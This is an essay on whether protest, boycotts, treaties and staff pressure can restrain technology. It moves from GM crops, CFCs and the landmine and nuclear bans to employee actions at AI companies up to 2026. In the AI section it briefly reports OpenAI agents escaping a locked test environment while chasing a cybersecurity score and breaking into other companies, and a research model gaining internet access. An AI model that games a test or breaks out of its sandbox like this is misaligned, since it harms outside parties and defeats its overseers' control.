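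Caution was easier to defend in 1998, when much of this research had not been done. But American officials had relaxed the gene-splicing rules of the 1970s as evidence of safety accumulated, and Europe mostly did not do the same for crops. The fear also spread to countries where rejecting modified crops was riskier. In 2002 Zambia refused modified maize sent as food aid during a severe shortage, citing health worries among its reasons.

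The campaigns against CFCs and GM crops succeeded with shoppers partly because the products were familiar, the threat was easy to describe, and retailers or manufacturers had a substitute ready. These conditions can hold whether or not the threat is real, so a campaign's success does not show that its cause was right.

### Harrison's estimates and the case of AI

Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in protests against AI development, looked at these and other cases to see whether protest could restrain AI. He estimated how much protest had raised the probability of each outcome.

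| Outcome | Added probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| European moratorium on new GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| National CFC bans in the late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Stricter ozone rules from 1990 | 1 to 10 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10 to 30 |

These are Harrison's judgements alone. He spent two to four hours on most of the cases but studied the crops in much more depth. His original method exaggerated the influence of protest by assuming that it had made each outcome certain, and he revised the definition after a reader pointed this out. He chose cases in which somebody had restrained a technology, so the table cannot show how often protest fails. The ranking is more useful than the numbers, and it fits the history above. Protest mattered more in the crop moratorium, where campaigners faced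 governments that disagreed with each other, than in the ozone treaty, where scientific evidence and commercial interests already supported a treaty.

Mikhail Samin objected that none of these campaigns had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered uniquely important to competitiveness. He thought AI was more like the railways, and that policymakers would treat it like CFCs only if scientists clearly agreed that it threatened human survival. Harrison replied that biotechnology, nuclear and fossil fuel companies also had a lot of money at stake. Biotechnology firms had spent more than $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003, which he thought was comparable to what companies were spending on AI. He accepted that AI might be more strategically important than his examples.

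Events since then support Samin on the first point. In 2023 Harrison put OpenAI's value at about $30 billion and Anthropic's at about $5 billion, and both are now worth far more. On the second point, governments have given up or limited nuclear weapons that their advisers considered vital, so restraint is possible even when a technology has strategic value. But the crop campaign is weak evidence about such cases, because few European ministers considered modified crops vital to their country's security.

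Harrison himself noted another difference, that frontier AI models have no obvious substitute. DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell its customers something else. A customer who leaves one AI company will usually go to another, which may push the first company to behave better but does little to reduce the use of AI.

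## Treaty bans and disruptive protest, 1997 to 2026

Campaigners against landmines had to persuade governments. Consumer boycotts had worked against spray cans and genetically modified crops, but consumers do not buy landmines. Several of the most powerful governments had no intention of giving up their mines, so the campaigners and a group of sympathetic governments pursued a ban without them.

### Banning landmines without the great powers

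An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it, and it can do so decades after a war has ended. In the mid-1990s governments were discussing mines under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any member could block a proposal. The talks produced only modest limits. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) wanted a ban with no exceptions.

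Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, got around the deadlock. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes a conference he held in Ottawa in October 1996 with 50 states and 24 observers, which he ended by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. A coalition of small and middle-sized countries worked on it with the campaigners, outside the UN's consensus rules, and 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December 1997. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten.

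The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, the 1997 Peace Prize, and called the treaty "to a considerable extent a result of their important work". The failure of the consensus talks supports that judgement, because it suggests how little governments would have agreed to without the campaign. But the campaigners could not convene a treaty conference themselves, so they needed a minister willing to risk embarrassment if no governments came back to sign.

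Since then, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 mines in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG. Some governments would have cleared their farmland anyway. The destruction of stockpiles is better evidence of the treaty's influence, since armies seldom destroy so many usable weapons without a reason.

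The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Global Rift argues that the treaty created a stigma that influenced them anyway, because for years the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines. That influence is hard to establish, since an army may not use mines simply because it has no front line to defend. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine.

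### Five countries leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed on 10 January and 20 February 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they cited the invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the United States had also recently suggested it might attach conditions to defending its NATO allies.

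A member of the Mine Ban Treaty must give six months' notice to leave and cannot leave during an armed conflict. A government that expects to need mines therefore has a reason to leave before a war starts. Ukraine was already at war, so it announced it was "suspending" the treaty instead. Landmine Monitor (2025), the ICBL's annual research report, calls this unlawful. The report's editor also described signs that Ukraine had used mines in 2024 and 2025, according to UN News (2025).

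Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Syria and Myanmar, which has never joined the treaty. The five departures from the treaty do not explain the 2025 figure, since the first took effect four days before the year ended.

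The treaty still has 162 members, about four fifths of the world's countries. It has lasted 29 years in most of them, but five governments withdrew once they thought they might have to fight Russia.

### Banning nuclear weapons without the countries that have them

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) took the landmine campaign as its model. In 2013 and 2014 sympathetic governments held three conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people and the environment. They then brought the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty came into force in January 2021. By the spring of 2025, 94 countries had signed it and 73 had ratified it, according to UNA-UK,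 a British association that supports the UN.

None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined the treaty, and neither has any member of NATO. The treaty allows a nuclear-armed country to join first and then destroy its weapons by a deadline, supervised by an authority that the members appoint.

Many of the countries that joined the landmine treaty had to destroy mines they owned. The main difference with the nuclear ban is that its members had no nuclear weapons left to destroy. South Africa had built six bombs, but it dismantled them about 25 years before the ban existed.

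South Africa chaired the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The members adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026)). They also agreed to set up a way to help victims of nuclear weapons and tests, but put off creating its trust fund (Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026)).

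The Arms Control Association, a group that favours disarmament, credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats and testing in its statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026). But it said the treaty "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". It asked the members to press those states to freeze the size of their forces, a request close to what Randall Forsberg proposed in 1980.

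A norm against nuclear weapons is unlikely by itself to disarm Russia or the United States. Supporters of the ban hope it will eventually make these weapons shameful, as the landmine treaty may have done for mines. But Finland and Poland withdrew from that treaty once they felt threatened, and nuclear-armed governments have a stronger reason to keep their weapons. They regard their arsenals as the final guarantee of their survival, while most armies treat mines as one useful weapon among many.

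### The end of New START

Including the great powers can prevent a treaty. In November 2026, American and Russian opposition kept a UN conference from agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference met under the same convention that had failed to ban landmines.

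When the nuclear powers did agree, however, their treaties limited real arsenals. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the last of them, New START, in 2010. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The warhead limit was about a quarter of the 1991 treaty's, though the two treaties counted warheads differently.

New START weakened well before it ended. Inspectors stopped visiting nuclear sites in 2020 because of the pandemic and never went back. The United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to PBS, he objected to American inspections while NATO countries were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits.

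In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but his government never replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving Russia and the United States with no legally binding limits on deploying their strategic weapons, as Liang (2026) notes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

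Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and said he wanted a better treaty. According to RFE/RL, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense when the United States faced several. Ten months later the Arms Control Association was still urging Washington and Moscow to return to sustained talks.

Agreements between Washington and Moscow accompanied deep cuts in both arsenals after the 1980s, and the ban treaty has achieved nothing comparable. But those agreements lasted only as long as both governments wanted them, while the ban treaty can survive a quarrel between the two because it never depended on either.

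### Do radicals help moderates?

The campaigners for these bans mostly lobbied diplomats. In the same years some climate activists blocked roads and damaged property, and critics said they were turning people against their own cause. The activists may instead have helped more moderate groups. A radical wing's influence on support for its movement's moderate wing is called the radical flank effect, and it can be positive or negative.

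The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term. According to NationofChange's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022), he studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that moderate groups received more money as other groups became more militant. But historical studies like this cannot easily separate cause from effect. Radicals may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already winning most of the attention.

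Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tried to isolate the cause with two online experiments on 2,772 people. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to eating animals. The researchers varied the group's tactics separately, so that it either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated that group.

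The second experiment did the same with 1,656 people and two climate groups. In the radical version, the first group damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

| Average rating of the moderate group | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
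| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| How radical its tactics seemed, climate | 19.1 | 14.9 |

Radical tactics by one group therefore raised support for the other among both Republicans and Democrats. The gain was small in both experiments, about 0.14 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary.

Simpson and his colleagues attribute the increase in support to a contrast effect. After participants read about radicals who threw stones, the moderate group's petitions and peaceful demonstrations seemed less radical to them, so they identified with the group more and supported it more. The opposite can also happen, when dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone in the movement. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments may have favoured contrast because participants read about the two groups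 in quick succession.

### Radical demands and radical tactics

The experiments gave little support to the argument that an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. In the climate study, half of the participants read that the first group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the others read that it wanted to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years. The difference did not significantly affect how participants rated the moderate group. In the animal rights study, a radical demand made people identify more with the moderate group but did not significantly increase their support for it.

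The radical demand did reduce support for the group that made it. Support for the first animal rights group was 2.53 out of 7 when it wanted to end meat-eating, compared with 4.46 when it wanted better farms. Radical tactics lowered its support by less, from 3.94 to 2.99. Simpson and his colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements as a guide to what a group is like.

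### The motorway blockade

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil, which wanted an end to new oil and gas licences, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) uses surveys of 1,415 people taken before and after the blockade. It links greater awareness of Just Stop Oil to greater support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, within two weeks.

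Because the protest was real, the result is more persuasive than one based on reactions to an invented group. But the researchers could not choose at random who heard about the blockade, and a UN climate summit that week may also have drawn people towards climate groups.

Before the blockade, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had already tested whether Just Stop Oil was damaging its cause. In spring 2022 it commissioned three British polls of about 2,000 people each, before and during an earlier round of disruption. Support for climate policies did not fall. But some protests probably do backfire. A Waging Nonviolence article (2022) that generally defends radical tactics gives the example of Extinction Rebellion stopping trains at rush hour in a mainly working-class area. Videos showed activists being dragged off the trains and lashing out, which the article describes as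 probably bad for their goals.

### When moderates distance themselves

The moderate groups in the American experiments said nothing about the radicals, but real groups often have to respond. *They’re going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults who were not activists. A radical group increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, and not when they endorsed them.

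The nuclear freeze organisers had similarly kept their distance from established peace groups. The Austrian result gives moderates a reason to criticise radicals in public, though doing so may make it harder to work with them later.

Contrast also requires people to know about both groups. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) point out in *Do Words Matter?* that someone reading the news may see a report of one protest with nothing to compare it to. They gave 1,907 people in Britain a single story about a moderate or radical climate protest, written in a neutral or negative tone. Participants could then donate up to £2 of the money they had earned in the study to a climate charity.

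Donations were slightly lower after negative stories, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.052). In an exploratory analysis of the neutral stories, readers found radical tactics less acceptable and less effective, and those views were associated with smaller donations. The money went to a charity, not a moderate protest group, so these results do not contradict the earlier experiments. They suggest that radicals may help less when the public has not heard of any moderates, which could be a problem for a young movement like the one against AI development.

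None of these studies measured whether a protest changed government policy. The experiments recorded reactions within a single session, and the motorway surveys covered about two weeks, so the effect could fade or reverse over several years. The studies also did not test the effects of violence against people. The radical animal rights group sometimes advocated it, but no group was described as injuring anyone.

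*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, a recent study, combines opinion surveys with an analysis of media coverage. It finds that the group attracted a lot of attention without turning the public or policymakers against Britain's plans to cut emissions to net zero. The effects on support for the wider climate movement and on state repression were less clear. In July 2024 a court sentenced five activists to four or five years in prison for planning the motorway blockade, though judges shortened their terms on appeal.

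Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, saying it had won its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences. The Labour Party had promised to stop issuing them before it won the 2024 election, but nobody has shown how much the blockades influenced that promise.

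## Staff pressure and resignations at AI companies, 2018 to 2026

Many of the people most worried about AI work for the companies that build it, unlike Just Stop Oil's members, who did not work for the oil companies they opposed. These AI workers can withhold skills their employers need, and Google's staff used that power in 2018 against a military contract.

### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Journalists revealed its role the following March. In April about 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) reports a dozen resignations.

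On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. The Star's *Google staff AI revolt jeopardises Pentagon cloud deals* (2018) reports that one of the protesters emailed the signers that afternoon, "Today was big". A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Greene wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that Google would still honour the existing contract, which ran until March 2019, and would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity. The protesters had won most of what they asked for, but not immediate cancellation.

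Google gave up little money at first. The contract was worth $9 million, although The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Losing researchers could have cost it more because, as Belfield described, AI skills were scarce. Google also sold to the public, so bad publicity hurt it more than it would a military contractor such as Palantir. Employees' threat to leave was credible. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 per cent of people in AI had left an employer over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

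Belfield also describes AI staff as a veto player, meaning a group that must agree before a change can happen. But Google's staff could veto only Google's part in Maven, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the programme, reports that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after 2019, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and that American forces used the resulting software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

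Kraus calls Google's withdrawal a major setback for Maven, so the protest may have delayed the project. One member of the Maven team blamed that delay for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a mistaken American drone strike in 2021, arguing that better software would have saved them. Nobody can check this claim, and early versions of the software were wrong more than half the time.

Google's promise on weapons, which its staff had won but management could delete by itself, lasted less than seven years. The company removed it in February 2025, two weeks after President Trump's second inauguration, which Pichai attended (Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025)). According to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*, the company's reason was the need to support the national security of democracies. Pi, Lichner and colleagues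 (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI and found that victories were often partial or reversible. They advise campaigners to treat carrying out a concession as a separate stage that needs its own pressure.

### Leaving OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues who doubted that its leaders took safety seriously enough, and in 2021 they founded a rival, Anthropic. They could now write a company's safety policy themselves, but they had also added a strong competitor to a race that many of them feared. OpenAI had lost some of the people most likely to object from inside, much as Hirschman would have expected.

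Staff pressure does not always favour caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and he was back within five days. Many of the employees stood to make money from a share sale that his dismissal had put at risk. Because their skills were scarce, they could overrule the board that was supposed to restrain the company.

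In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI more capable than people, resigned. Sutskever was also the company's chief scientist. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded the team.

The same week, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which explained why so few leavers had spoken openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let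 staff warn the public about risks.

Kokotajlo's refusal probably achieved more than most resignations, because it helped free others to speak. The terms he refused were also easy for OpenAI to give up, since they embarrassed the company as soon as they became public and dropping them did not slow its research.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, where its model Claude came to run the language features of Maven's software. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon had accepted limits on both in earlier terms.

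On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on the 27th to concede, according to Hendrix's *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026). Amodei said on the 26th that officials had threatened to call Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label he described as "historically reserved for US adversaries" (TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*). They applied the label the next day. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic has challenged the label in court, with mixed results.

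OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. According to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Altman had been negotiating a contract while telling the Pentagon that he shared Anthropic's two concerns and that it should not use the label. OpenAI's quick agreement supports the replaceability argument, but replacing Claude in practice was harder than signing a new contract. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said that fitting a new model into classified systems took a lot of work, and that the department would never again depend on one supplier. Refusal therefore gave Anthropic some leverage, but would give less to companies that tried it later.

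Anthropic's leaders made this refusal, though their own researchers may have limited how far they could compromise. Staff at rival companies supported the refusal. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter urging their own leaders to hold to the same two limits, and that some had backed Anthropic in a court filing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over OpenAI's deal, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Both staff and customers had objected, so it is hard to say which influenced him.

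### Why Google's staff lost the second time

Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose" that April. The contract says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but legal experts say the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to comply. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number of signatories later reached about a thousand, from a workforce more than twice as large as in 2018. Google told them it "proudly" worked with the military.

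Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees what had changed. One who had resigned over Maven said layoffs had weakened staff, and organising had become harder because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the first protest. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues did not know about the contract. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, had already noted signs that resistance to military work was weakening.

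Senior people were also reluctant to act. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a departing researcher describes asking respected figures for help over several months and says that "nearly all declined". However, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Google also had more to lose by refusing than in 2018, when it gave up a small contract and the hope of a larger one. In 2026 the government was trying to drive Anthropic out of military supply chains, and most of Google's competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Even a united staff might have struggled to persuade Google to refuse under those conditions.

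### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

In February 2026, the same month that it refused the Pentagon, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt the development of its models if it could not control their risks. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. Several safety researchers publicly resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic that month, according to Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026).

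If Anthropic's argument is right, no company can credibly promise to stop by itself. Anthropic's leaders publicly drew that conclusion on 4 June, when they called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. By then Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight.

### The letter that the bosses signed

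On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research.

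An early version of the page listed 1,171 signers, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 by 2 August. The signers were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The Maven letter set employees against their management, whereas Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed this one. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also published its own statement of support, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is therefore better evidence of what the companies wanted from Washington than of what staff could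 force their employers to do.

The statement may still have helped with a problem that no single company could solve. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, said he signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Someone at Anthropic who privately favours a slowdown learns little from a colleague who agrees, but can see from hundreds of signatures at rival companies that those companies might also agree to one.

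### The pauses and Coxon's resignation

Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In August the company halted training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls. On 28 August it began training a model much more powerful than its best public one. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company again stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Both halts followed containment failures, and nobody has traced either to the July letter. They suggest that a company can stop on its own for a week or two, even while competing with other developers.

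Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic during these events. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, dates his announcement to 7 September, while The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) gives 8 September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He believed no company could safely build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

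Several researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping superhuman AI under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees with more seniority were more worried.

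Hubinger and Marks's support made the resignation harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's opinion. Officials in the White House Thomson described kept quiet to preserve their influence, whereas Hubinger and Marks spoke openly without leaving, perhaps because their chief executive had been saying similar things and Anthropic could not easily replace them. But they were describing the danger in general, not refusing to work on a particular model, so management had little reason to punish them.

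Later that month Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Coxon's post may have added to the pressure, but Anthropic had been asking for a way to pause since June, and in July Altman had talked about pacing AI.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say what they had shared.

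The researchers set out their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models could still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

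In both accounts, the dispute concerned what Korbak told an outsider. A company can have good reasons to restrict such information, even when the outsider is an invited evaluator. Without knowing what the three shared, the public can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used one as a pretext. Either way, the dismissals could have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, as the researchers feared.

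### Evaluators inside the companies

The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors into the company. Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

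These partial insiders have an advantage over George Ball, whose colleagues could ignore his doubts about Vietnam in private. If a company ignores an evaluator's warning, the public may still be able to read the warning. But the evaluators depend on the company for access, which gives them a reason to avoid a quarrel. OpenAI had made its promise before it dismissed the three researchers, so their letter did not produce the policy, though it may have made the promise harder to break.

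### How much did staff change?

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) makes the strongest case for staff influence. Employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

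People who describe staff influence at AI companies have reasons to exaggerate it or play it down. Researchers may want credit. OpenAI said that its positions depended on how quickly its technology was advancing, which makes its leaders look less swayed by staff pressure. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company, but a White House official called it an incredible partner. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to embrace safety and regulation to keep their best researchers. This account is useful because an investor has no obvious motive to flatter the staff.

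Other pressures could have changed OpenAI's position on the state bills without any internal argument. AI agents had broken into real companies, and public anger was growing. Curi's sources said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and preferred to shape it. Staff influence is a more likely explanation for the cancelled donation, because researchers had objected to that particular group. But with elections approaching, a large gift to it could also have become a political embarrassment.

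Staff influence probably now depends on a much smaller group than it did in 2018. Companies compete fiercely for the best-paid researchers, some of whom have received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ordinary engineers have faced layoffs, and the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought automation was making protest harder. This difference in bargaining power would help to explain how a few researchers could influence OpenAI's politics while about a thousand Google employees could not stop a contract. Belfield expected that a growing supply of trained people might weaken the bargaining power of staff. AI that writes most of a company's code could weaken it faster, and if AI also takes over research, even the top researchers may lose their leverage.

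### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November Amodei turned the general calls for a slowdown into a proposal for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and it would let the government block dangerous training. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

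The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on its successor. If a company needs 180 days to get from one such model to the next, waiting 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half, assuming all work stopped during the wait. In practice, people and older models could keep working, so the cycle would lengthen by less.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Anthropic can afford assessments and testing more easily than a new competitor could. It raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public that month. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because that rule would hold back the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give others time to catch up.

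Amodei could also have a commercial motive and still be proposing useful rules. DuPont stood to profit from limits on CFCs, and the limits protected the ozone layer anyway.

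## Quiet lobbying and public campaigns on AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Amodei's plan needs Congress to pass it. People who fear AI but do not run AI companies have tried to influence governments in two ways. Policy insiders in ministries, official institutes and think tanks advise the few people who draft the rules. Campaigners organise the public and hope politicians will follow.

### What the policy insiders won

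In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government. Days later Britain set up an institute to test such models itself, and other countries copied it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to test their most capable models for dangerous behaviour and to disclose information about them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts all three as results of the insiders' approach. Governments were also reacting to the sudden success of ChatGPT, so some of these measures would probably have happened without the insiders.

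President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute, still tests frontier models after a change of government in 2024. The AI Act also remains in force, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The Act's rules for the most capable models have become stronger in practice, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

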